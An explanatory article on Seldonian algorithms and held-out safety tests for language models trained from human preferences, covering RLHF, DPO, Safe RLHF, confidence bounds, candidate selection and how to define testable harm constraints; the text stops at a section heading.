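# Seldonian algorithms and held-out safety tests for preference-trained language models

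## What is a Seldonian algorithm, and what does it add to preference training?

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine-learning algorithm that limits the probability of returning a model that violates a user's constraint. The user chooses the constraint, such as a ceiling on how often a model gives harmful answers, and the limit on that probability, written δ, such as 5%. If the data don't provide enough evidence that a model meets the constraint, the algorithm returns "no solution found" (NSF) instead of a model. Philip Thomas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, developed the idea with co-authors between 2015 and 2019 for tasks such as predicting students' grades and setting insulin doses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that learn from human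 preferences.

### How a language model learns from preferences

A language model takes a prompt $x$ and produces a response $y$ one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that earn reward, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy, with prompts as the situations and responses as the actions. Because it samples its responses, it can answer the same prompt harmlessly one time and harmfully the next, so any statement about how harmful a model is has to be about averages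 or probabilities.

After pre-training a model on a large body of text, developers train it further. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists three stages of this later training: instruction tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be verified. Developers use preference fine-tuning for qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as tone, tact and harmlessness.

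Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests apologizing politely, giving a reason and proposing a new date. The other suggests telling the professor that you were busy, since professors have to deal with it. A human labeller marks the first as better, which adds one entry to the dataset, made up of the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$.

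The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects such choices to scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response depends on its lead over the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Because these predictions depend only on the difference between scores, adding ten points to every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine which score should count as zero. This is a problem for requiring that a score stay below zero, but not for finding better responses.

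Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network whose scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to earn high reward without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after instruction tuning:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

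The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Its weight is β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without the penalty the new model can collapse to a few high-scoring answers. There are too many possible responses to compute the objective exactly, so training consists of sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting θ.

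Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the same paper introduced, reaches the same objective by a shortcut. For any reward function $r$, the best policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale so that everything sums to one. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and is out of reach in practice. But solving the equation for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that mentions no reward model. Let $s_\theta$ measure how much more likely a response has become than it was under the reference model:

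$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

This quantity takes the place of the reward, and the loss is an average over the recorded comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1+e^{\,s_\theta(x,y_l)-s_\theta(x,y_w)}\Big)\Big]$$

Minimising the loss makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the reference model. The effect is strongest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The model trains on a fixed set of comparisons and generates no responses during training.

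### Safe RLHF and the limits of a constraint in training

Neither objective contains a limit on harm. Harmlessness enters only through the labellers' choices, where it competes with helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, but a single preference label has to combine the two judgments. *Safe RLHF* therefore collects them separately, using one set of comparisons to train a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and another to train a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Comparisons alone don't determine which score should count as zero, so labellers also marked each response as harmful or harmless, and an extra term in the cost model's loss pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless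 ones below.

Ideally every response would then have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues judged that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and put a constraint on the average in its place:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0$$

With $d=0$ the average cost must not exceed zero, and a larger $d$ is stricter. Safe RLHF used $d=3$ in its second and third training rounds. It subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training, raising it while the estimated average cost is too high and lowering it once the cost is low enough. This worked better than the seven fixed weights tested, which ranged from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights advanced one goal at the expense of the other, and the middle ones improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. After three rounds, human labellers marked 2.45% of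 responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, down from 53.08%.

That is a large improvement, and training had not used the evaluation prompts that came from public datasets. But the constraint applies to the average cost over every prompt the distribution could produce, which training can only estimate. Safe RLHF estimates it with a moving average of the cost model's recent outputs, some of which are for responses from slightly earlier versions of the language model. Training also adjusts the language model to lower its cost on the training prompts, so its cost may well be lower on those prompts than on new ones.

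A model that breaks the constraint can also pass by luck. In an invented example, a model's true average cost is +0.1, just above the limit of zero, and individual costs have a standard deviation of 3. The average over 500 random prompts then has a standard error of about 0.13 and comes out at or below zero roughly 23% of the time. Checking many versions of a model during training makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck.

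Safe RLHF has no step that allows for the error in its estimate, and no step at which it could return no model. This doesn't show that a model trained with it is unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues also criticize Safe RLHF for lacking formal guarantees about its constraint, and they trained models with it at five thresholds to test whether they met the limits. On a large held-out dataset, the models met average-cost limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed those of −9 and −12. With only one trial at each threshold, the results don't give a failure rate, but they show that a model trained towards a limit can fail to meet it.

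### The Seldonian requirement

A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

$D$ is the data, $a$ is the learning algorithm and $a(D)$ is the algorithm's output on that data. The constraint function $g$ assigns each model a number, which is zero or less if the model is acceptable and positive if it is not. For the Safe RLHF constraint, $g$ is the model's true average cost minus a tolerance τ. NSF counts as acceptable by convention, because returning no model harms nobody. To meet the requirement, Seldonian algorithms usually hold out part of the data for one statistical test of the finished model.

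Only $D$ is random in the formula. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) explain this at some length in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* because readers tend to misunderstand it. A given model either meets the constraint or it doesn't, so "the probability that this model is safe" can only be 0 or 1. But the algorithm can produce a different model from each dataset. If 1,000 teams each collected a fresh dataset from the same source and ran the same algorithm with δ = 0.05, at most about 50 of them should end up with an unacceptable model. The requirement is a property of the algorithm, much as a false-positive rate is a property of a medical test and not of a patient.

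The limit of 50 unacceptable models applies to all 1,000 runs, including those that return no model. Suppose the training step only ever produces unacceptable models. The test may still pass one in twenty of them, which meets the requirement even though every model returned is unacceptable. The probability that a model which passed is acceptable therefore depends on how good the candidates were as well as on δ, and setting δ to 0.05 doesn't guarantee that it is 95%.

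Thomas and colleagues show that an algorithm cannot limit its chance of returning a bad model to 5% by choosing any model that the data indicate is acceptable with 95% confidence. Each unacceptable model has up to a 5% chance of looking acceptable, and searching through many models increases the chance of picking one that does. The probability of choosing a bad model can be as high as δ times the number of models considered, which is 100% for twenty models at δ = 0.05.

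A requirement can contain two different probabilities. For example, a user might define $g$ as a model's harm rate (the share of its responses that are harmful) minus 1%, and set δ to 5%. The 1% is the highest harm rate that an acceptable model may have, and the 5% is the allowed risk that the algorithm returns a model that exceeds it. Other methods bound the expected amount of harm instead of the chance of exceeding a limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes such bounds as tighter on average but open to occasional violations, and Seldonian bounds as more conservative.

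### Who carries the burden

A standard learning algorithm searches for the parameters θ that maximise an objective $f(\theta)$ chosen by the designer. A user who wants to rule out some behaviour can add a penalty to the objective or restrict the set of permitted models. Adding a penalty means finding the right weight for it, as the seven fixed weights in the Safe RLHF experiments illustrate. To restrict the set of models, the user has to know beforehand which parameter settings are safe, and nobody knows that for a large neural network.

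Thomas and colleagues moved the search up a level. The designer now looks for an algorithm, and the probability requirement is a condition on that algorithm:

$$\max_{a}\;f(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr\big(g_i(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta_i\quad\text{for each constraint } i$$

The designer must ensure that the condition holds for any $g$ in a broad class, before knowing which one a user will pick. The user picks $g$ and δ without needing to know which models satisfy them, and only has to recognise bad behaviour when they see it. If the designer's argument relies on an approximation, such as treating a sample average as normally distributed, the algorithm is called quasi-Seldonian. It needs less data, but its guarantee holds only approximately.

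Their insulin experiment shows the difference this makes. The algorithms had to adjust how much insulin a simulated person with type 1 diabetes injects before meals, under the constraint that low blood sugar, which can kill, must not become more common than under the current treatment. A standard algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar in its objective often proposed treatments that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. The experiment used a simulator, and the problem was far smaller than training a language model. But the standard algorithm's failure is a concern in preference training too, because a penalty discourages harm without limiting the chance of a harmful result.

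### Origins and what the method leaves out

Most of the method was in place by 2015, when *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) presented a reinforcement-learning algorithm for settings where a bad policy has serious consequences. The user chose a minimum level of performance and a value for δ, and the algorithm returned either a new policy or "No Solution Found". It could guard only against poor performance. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) extended the constraint to anything the user wants to avoid and gave the framework its name. A version appeared in the journal *Science* in 2019.

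The name comes from Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, who predicts the future of whole societies in terms of probabilities. Asimov also wrote the three laws of robotics, which forbid harm absolutely. The *Science* paper argues that the laws fail in his stories because they leave no room for probability. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language overview from the same group, states that an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act.

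The Seldonian framework does not give machines morality or human-like values, and it does not prevent harms that the user never thought of. A language model can cause many such harms. The labellers for Safe RLHF worked from a list of 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and called a response safe if it posed no risk in any of them. A Seldonian algorithm that used the resulting cost model could limit the chance of returning a model that is too harmful by that list. If a harm isn't on the list and the cost model doesn't happen to detect it, $g$ doesn't include it, and a smaller δ or a larger dataset won't change that.

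## How do candidate selection and the held-out safety test work?

A Seldonian algorithm usually searches for a good model on one part of the data and checks that model on another. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the UMass Amherst group that developed the method, notes that other designs are possible, because any algorithm that meets the probability requirement counts as Seldonian. Thomas and colleagues split the data this way for regression, and Chittepu and colleagues did so for language models. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, describes software that applies the same design to any model with adjustable parameters, including deep neural networks.

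### The four steps

1. Split the data $D$ at random into candidate data $D_c$ and a safety set $D_s$.
2. Using only $D_c$, train and choose a single model, the candidate $\theta_c$.
3. Run the candidate on the safety set and compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on $g(\theta_c)$.
4. If $U\le 0$, return the candidate. Otherwise return NSF.

For a language model, the data are prompts. In step 3 the candidate generates a response to each safety prompt, and a scorer (a person or another model) turns each response into an estimate of $g$. If $g$ is the harm rate minus a limit of 5%, a harmful response gives an estimate of 0.95 and a harmless one gives −0.05. These estimates are unbiased because their average over all possible prompts and responses equals $g$. If the constraint is on average cost, the estimate is the response's cost minus the tolerance τ. The pseudocode that Chittepu and colleagues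 published leaves out τ. The omission makes no difference when τ is zero, but it would make the test too lenient for a stricter limit such as −4.

When a user sets several constraints, the algorithm computes a bound for each and returns the candidate only if every bound is at most zero.

Nobody has a rule for how much data to hold out. Thomas and colleagues used 20% of the data for candidate selection and 80% for the safety test. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40% and 60%, calls that choice arbitrary and says the best split is an open question. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) held out only 10% in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. They trained neural networks to summarize records about people so that predictions based on the summaries can't treat groups too differently. Chittepu and colleagues used 4,000 samples for the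 safety test and 72,000 for training. Model size probably explains much of the difference, since fitting a line to exam scores takes far fewer examples than training a neural network.

The split should be random. The UMass code doesn't shuffle the data, which is harmless there because it simulates every point independently from the same distribution. Files of real prompts are often sorted by topic or date, so splitting one without shuffling could leave one kind of prompt out of the safety set.

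### Computing the upper bound

Let $\hat g_1,\dots,\hat g_m$ be the estimates from $m$ safety prompts. Their average and standard deviation are

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat g_i,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\hat g_i-\bar g)^2}$$

The average alone isn't enough, because it falls below the true value of $g$ about half the time. The algorithm therefore adds a margin. The most common choice comes from Student's t-test:

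$$U_t=\bar g+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\;t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

Here $s/\sqrt m$ is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample average and the true average. The multiplier $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is the value that a random number from Student's t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom falls below with probability $1-\delta$. For δ = 0.05 and a large safety set, it is about 1.645.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a different bound:

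$$U_H=\bar g+(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest values an estimate can take, and ln is the natural logarithm. The standard deviation does not appear, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variation the range permits.

The two bounds can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the limit on the harm rate is 5%, δ is 0.05, and 30 of 1,000 responses to the safety prompts are harmful. The estimates average −0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. The t bound is −0.02 + 0.009 = −0.011, so the candidate passes. With $b-a=1$, the Hoeffding bound is −0.02 + 0.039 = +0.019, and the algorithm returns NSF. At the same observed harm rate, the candidate would need about 3,750 safety prompts to pass under the Hoeffding bound.

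Hoeffding's bound holds for any distribution within the stated range, as long as the estimates are independent, so an algorithm that uses it is Seldonian. The t bound is exact only for normally distributed data. For other data, it relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values is approximately normal. Because of this approximation, an algorithm that uses the t bound is quasi-Seldonian.

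By this standard, the language-model algorithm of Chittepu and colleagues is quasi-Seldonian when it uses the t bound, as it did in their experiments. Their theorem assumes normality. But Philip Thomas, who is also an author of that paper, argued with other colleagues in 2019 that a quasi-Seldonian algorithm shouldn't count as Seldonian just because it adds an assumption that real data meet only approximately.

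The approximation can fail badly when harm is rare. If the limit is 0.5% and the safety set has 200 prompts, a model with a true harm rate of 1% has a 13% chance of giving no harmful responses. The standard deviation is then zero, so the t bound adds no margin and the model passes. This unacceptable model therefore passes 13% of the time, although δ is 5%. Hoeffding's bound avoids the error, but its margin here is almost nine percentage points, so no model could pass.

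Researchers mostly choose the t bound. Luo and colleagues found Hoeffding's inequality too conservative for their datasets. They report that the t-test kept failure rates low enough in their experiments and in earlier ones. Hoeffding's inequality also requires a known range, but a cost model's scores have no natural minimum or maximum.

### Why the guarantee holds

The algorithm returns an unacceptable model only if the candidate is unacceptable, so that $g(\theta_c)>0$, and also passes the test, so that $U\le 0$. In that case $U$ is lower than $g(\theta_c)$, which means that the upper bound has fallen below the truth. Therefore

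$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))>0\big)=\Pr\big(g(\theta_c)>0,\;U\le 0\big)\le\Pr\big(U<g(\theta_c)\big)\le\delta$$

The last inequality depends on the split. An upper confidence bound falls below the true value with probability at most δ if the model is fixed before the sample is drawn. The candidate depends only on $D_c$, so for any particular $D_c$ the candidate is fixed and the safety set is a fresh random sample. The bound therefore fails with probability at most δ for every possible $D_c$, and so also on average over all of them.

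The proof doesn't depend on how candidate selection works. A developer could choose the candidate with RLHF, with another training method or by guessing, and the guarantee would be the same. Bad candidate selection only makes the algorithm return NSF more often.

The proof requires that nothing about the candidate depends on the safety set, including settings such as the learning rate, which developers often choose by trying several values and comparing results. Luo and colleagues created additional datasets for this purpose because repeated evaluation on the same data would have biased their estimates.

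### Why the training data cannot serve as the test

The safety test computes its bound from held-out data rather than the training data, because a model chosen for doing well on certain prompts will usually do worse on others.

Imagine 100 candidate models, each with a true harm rate of 2%, and a limit of 1.5%. All of them are unacceptable. A developer scores each model on its own random sample of 200 prompts and picks the one with the fewest harmful responses. For a single model, the chance of no harmful responses is $0.98^{200}$, or about 1.8%. The chance that at least one of the 100 models has none is

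$$1-(1-0.98^{200})^{100}\approx 83\%$$

For yes-or-no judgments there is an exact bound. If a model gives no harmful responses to 200 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is the rate $p$ at which that result would have a 5% chance. Solving $(1-p)^{200}=0.05$ gives $p\approx 1.49\%$, which is under the limit. The developer would therefore accept an unacceptable model about 83% of the time, although the bound is supposed to fail at most 5% of the time. The formula is correct, but it applies to a model chosen before anyone has seen its scores, and here the developer chose the model because of them.

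A fresh safety set removes the problem. On 200 new prompts, the chosen model again has only a 1.8% chance of giving no harmful responses. One harmful response would raise the bound to about 2.35%, and the model would fail the test.

Training a real model involves many more than 100 versions, but they resemble one another and share the same data, so the 83% figure doesn't apply. The error is still in the same direction. Luo and colleagues compared their algorithm with six others, which they tuned to meet the fairness limit on validation data. Four of the six still had a large probability of breaking the limit on test data for the same task.

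The same reasoning explains why the algorithm tests one candidate and stops. If it tried another model on the same safety set after each failure, the safety set would gradually become part of the selection. Testing several options can still be valid if their order is fixed in advance. The procedure in *Available Guardrails* (2026), which concerns predictors that may decline to answer, chooses a design on one part of the data, then tests thresholds in a fixed order on another part and stops at the first failure. It can accept an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ if the test is valid.

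### Choosing a candidate that is likely to pass

An algorithm that always returned NSF would satisfy the Seldonian requirement but be useless. If candidate selection looked only for the most helpful model, the candidate would often fail the safety test, and the algorithm would return NSF. Candidate selection therefore looks for the most helpful model among those it predicts will pass.

The prediction copies the formula of the safety test but uses the candidate data. With the t bound it is

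$$\hat U=\bar g_c+2\,\frac{s_c}{\sqrt{m}}\;t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

The average $\bar g_c$ and the standard deviation $s_c$ are computed from the candidate data, but $m$ is still the number of prompts in the safety set. Setting $m$ to the size of the candidate data would give the wrong margin. With 9,000 candidate prompts and 1,000 safety prompts, for instance, the predicted margin would be only two-thirds of the margin needed in the safety test, even with the factor of 2.

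The factor of 2 deliberately widens the margin. The UMass tutorial calls it "a hack" and explains that without it the algorithm tends to be overconfident when the objective and the constraint conflict. There are two reasons for this, and the simpler one applies even if the estimates from the candidate data are accurate. When more helpfulness means more harm, the search tends to stop at the edge of what the constraint allows. If the safety test's margin is $w$, the search without widening would stop at a model with $g=-w$. That model passes only if its average on the safety set is $-w$ or lower, which happens only about half the time. With a doubled margin, the search stops near $g=-2w$. The candidate then fails only if its average on the safety set is more than $w$ above the true value of $g$, which has a probability of about δ.

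The other reason for the extra margin is overfitting. The search uses the same candidate data repeatedly, so the model it chooses looks safer on those data than it is, and its true $g$ is higher than the estimate.

A toy problem in UMass Amherst's *Coding Environment Setup* shows the effect of the doubled margin. The data are 5,000 points where $y$ equals $x$ plus random noise, and the algorithm has to fit a line with as small a mean squared error as possible. The best line has an error of 1, but the user requires an error between 1.25 and 2, an artificial demand that conflicts with the objective. The algorithm found a line, given in UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection*, with a true error of about 1.34. With 3,000 points in the safety set, the test needs a margin of roughly 0.04 above 1.25. Doubling that margin gives about 0.09, which raises the lower limit to about 1.34, almost exactly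 where the search stopped.

The tutorial's code gives every line with a predicted bound above zero a score below −100,000, to keep the search away from lines that would fail. It lowers the score further as the bound rises, which steers the search back towards lines that should pass. Luo et al. and Chittepu et al. trained neural networks and instead used an adjustable penalty, much like the λ in Safe RLHF.

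Luo and colleagues also measured how much the widening matters. In a hard setting, they allowed a difference of at most 3.5 percentage points between the rates of positive predictions for men and women, with δ = 0.01. Widening factors of 1, 1.25 and 1.5 never produced a solution. A factor of 1.75 did so in 90% of runs and a factor of 2 in all of them. At 2.25 and above the algorithm still always returned a model, but predictions based on it were no better than guessing. With δ = 0.1 and looser limits, the factor made little difference. (Their printed formula multiplies the whole bound by the factor, which couldn't move it from one side of zero to the other. The accompanying text describes a wider interval.)

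The best factor therefore depends on the problem, and too large a factor can ruin the model. The choice of factor doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the safety test uses the ordinary bound regardless of the search.

Chittepu and colleagues adapted the prediction to language models, where each training step uses only a small batch of responses. They required the estimated average cost plus $K(\delta)$ standard deviations to stay at or below τ, with

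$$K(\delta)=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt m}$$

$B$ is the batch size, and they chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. For a batch of 128 responses, a safety set of 4,000 and δ = 0.1, $K(\delta)$ is about 0.5. The training constraint therefore requires an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit, while the safety test requires a margin of only about 0.02 standard deviations. Nearly all of the training margin comes from the batch size. A model that meets the training constraint should pass the test easily, but it may be more cautious than the test requires.

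### What δ does not limit

Because δ applies to all runs, including those that end in NSF, the share of unsafe models among those returned can be much higher than δ.

Suppose that 90% of the candidates a developer's training produces are unsafe. Unsafe candidates pass the test 5% of the time and safe ones pass half the time. Over 1,000 runs with fresh data, the results would be:

| Candidate | Runs | Model returned | NSF |
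|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Safe | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 | 905 |

The algorithm returns an unsafe model in 45 of 1,000 runs, or 4.5%, so it meets the requirement. But it returns only 95 models in total, so about 47% of the models it returns are unsafe. If only 10% of the candidates were unsafe and everything else, including the test and δ, stayed the same, it would return 455 models, of which 5, or about 1%, would be unsafe.

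Published descriptions don't always make this distinction. Luo and colleagues write that any model learned by such an algorithm has at least a $1-\delta$ probability of being fair. Chittepu and colleagues end their proof by inferring that the candidate itself is acceptable with probability at least $1-\delta$, but only 10% of the candidates in the table are acceptable. Their theorem doesn't need this inference, because the earlier lines of the proof already limit the chance of returning an unacceptable model.

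A weaker statement about returned models does follow from the guarantee:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{returned})=\frac{\Pr(\text{unsafe and returned})}{\Pr(\text{returned})}\le\frac{\delta}{\Pr(\text{returned})}$$

If an algorithm with δ = 0.05 returns a model in nearly every run, at most about 5% of the models it returns are unsafe. If it returns one in only 9.5% of runs, as in the table, that limit rises to 53%. So a model that passes the safety test deserves more suspicion if its training method's candidates usually fail. A developer who trains a single large model won't know the return rate, because measuring it requires repeating the whole procedure on many fresh datasets.

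## What must a harm constraint look like to be testable?

The safety test takes one number from each response, averages the numbers and adds a margin. A user who wants to limit harm therefore has to express the requirement as an average over responses. "The model should be harmless" gives the test nothing to average. This sentence does:

> For questions chosen at random from those that users sent last month, at most 1% of the model's answers are harmful according to at least two of three trained reviewers.

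It names a source of prompts, a way to judge each answer and a limit. Adding a value for δ completes the constraint.

### From a wish to a number

Thomas and colleagues ask the user for a sample statistic, a rule for computing an estimate from data, and define $g$ through that statistic's expected value. Their classification algorithm also accepts arithmetic formulas built from constants and standard quantities, such as the false negative rate for women. A hospital could require that a classifier mistake a malignant tumour for a benign one at most 0.1% of the time.

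Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D*, a guide to the Seldonian Toolkit, uses the example of a bank that wants its credit model to treat men and women fairly. The constraint compares the shares of men and women that the model labels as high risk, and requires the smaller share to be at least 0.9 times the larger, with δ = 0.05. If the model labels 30% of men as high risk, it must label between 27% and 33.3% of women that way. *Tutorial D* warns that this constraint, though testable, may not be the right definition of fairness for a real bank.

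For a language model, the statistic has to score the candidate's own answers, since those are what users read. Its definition must include the settings used to generate the answers, because a model that refuses under greedy search, which always picks the most probable token, may still give a harmful answer in one random sample out of ten. Dai and colleagues generated responses for their training data at several temperatures (the temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is), but used greedy search for their plots of reward and cost.

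A harm constraint must also specify the source of the prompts, because the harm rate depends on it. Suppose a model answers 20% of dangerous requests harmfully and all other requests harmlessly. Its harm rate is 20% on a test set of dangerous requests, but 0.2% on ordinary traffic in which one request in 100 is dangerous. A limit of 1% would reject the model if it were tested on the dangerous requests and accept it if it were tested on ordinary traffic.

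The limit must also make sense on its own. Thomas and colleagues contrast it with the weight λ on a penalty for bad behaviour, whose right value depends on the scale of the training objective, which users rarely know. A limit uses the same unit as the harm, so a doctor or a regulator can argue about whether a 1% rate of harmful answers is too high without knowing anything about the training.

Hoeffding's bound also needs a known range. Yes-or-no labels already have one, and a developer can give a cost model's scores one by clipping them, for example by raising every cost below −10 to −10 and lowering every cost above 10 to 10. Raising the lowest costs doesn't weaken the guarantee because it can only increase the average, but lowering the highest costs is riskier because it understates how bad the worst answers are. Clipping to this range also leaves a large Hoeffding margin, about 0.39 cost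 points with 4,000 safety prompts and δ = 0.05.

### Why comparisons alone don't fix zero

Safe RLHF's limit of zero on the average cost has a definite meaning only if a cost of zero does. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between costs, so adding a number $b(x)$, which may differ from prompt to prompt, to the cost of every response to $x$ leaves its predictions unchanged. The average cost does change:

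$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)+b(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[b(x)\big]$$

If a language model's average cost is −1 under one cost model, it is +2 under a second that adds 3 to every cost. Both cost models fit the labellers' choices equally well, but the language model meets a limit of zero only under the first. Details of training, such as the network's starting weights, determine which cost model a developer gets. Changing the threshold to −4, for example, doesn't solve the problem, because neither number has a fixed meaning. The shift can also vary between prompts, and no single threshold can correct for that.

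*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) raises a related problem with the spacing of costs. Two sets of costs can rank every response identically but have different averages, so that only one satisfies a constraint. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the gaps between costs from how often labellers disagree. But it predicts 99.3% agreement for a gap of 5 and 99.995% for a gap of 10, so a realistic number of comparisons can hardly distinguish the two.

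### Anchoring zero with safety labels

Dai and colleagues fixed the position of zero with the labels that mark each response as harmful or harmless. Let $y^+$ be the response that a labeller considers more harmful and $y^-$ the other, and let $s$ be +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. For each comparison, their cost model minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y^+)-C(x,y^-)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s^+C(x,y^+)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s^-C(x,y^-)\big)$$

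The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The other two decrease as the costs of harmful responses rise above zero and the costs of harmless ones fall below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that has zero cost and lies on the border between safe and unsafe. Adding $b(x)$ to the costs now changes the loss, so the costs can no longer shift freely.

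Adding the label terms to a cost model trained on the first round of data raised its test-set accuracy from 69.5% to 74.5% on preferences and from 55.4% to 95.6% on safety labels. Without those terms, the model's costs for safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no threshold could have separated the two. Chittepu and colleagues left the label terms out of their cost model, which makes the meaning of their thresholds less clear.

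Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that comparisons can still push a harmless response's cost above zero. In their toy example, labellers mark two responses as safe but consider one slightly more harmful. Comparisons push that response's cost up, while its safety label pulls it down. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. At that ratio, if the safer response has a cost of −0.9, the two effects balance when the other has a cost of about +0.1, on the unsafe side.

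However, the example counts each label once, while the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both labels again for every comparison. With that weighting, the cost is −0.45, which is on the safe side. So the position of zero depends on how heavily the loss weights labels against comparisons, but the example doesn't show that the published loss misplaces it.

Pandit and colleagues instead trained a classifier on safe and unsafe labels alone. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, which meets the requirement of Hoeffding's inequality for bounded values. Dai and colleagues had tried using a classifier's scores as the cost signal for training, and found that this improved harmlessness much less than using their cost model. The Seldonian guarantee doesn't depend on how candidate selection works, so a developer can use costs learned from comparisons for training and safe-or-unsafe labels for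 the safety test.

### Constraints relative to the reference model

Another way to deal with the missing zero is to compare the candidate with the reference model on the same prompts:

$$g(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)-C(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]-\tau$$

Here $y$ is the candidate's response, $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's response, and τ is the largest acceptable increase in average cost. Both costs contain the same $b(x)$, so it cancels. Thomas and colleagues also used a relative constraint for insulin, which compared a new treatment with the current one.

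Comparing responses to the same prompt can also make the test more precise. Suppose each model's costs have a standard deviation of 3, and the two models' costs on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8 because some prompts tend to produce harmful answers from any model. The differences then have a standard deviation of about 1.9. With separate prompts for each model, the figure would be about 4.2, and the margin would be more than twice as wide.

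A relative constraint can't show that a model is safe if the reference model isn't. The model that Dai and colleagues started from gave harmful answers to more than half of their evaluation prompts, and an equally harmful candidate would satisfy a relative constraint with τ = 0. Small increases can also accumulate. If a developer trains ten models in a row, compares each with the one before and allows an increase of 0.2 each time, the last model's average cost can be 1.8 points above the first's. Comparing every model with the original reference prevents this drift.

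### Average cost, harm rate or tail

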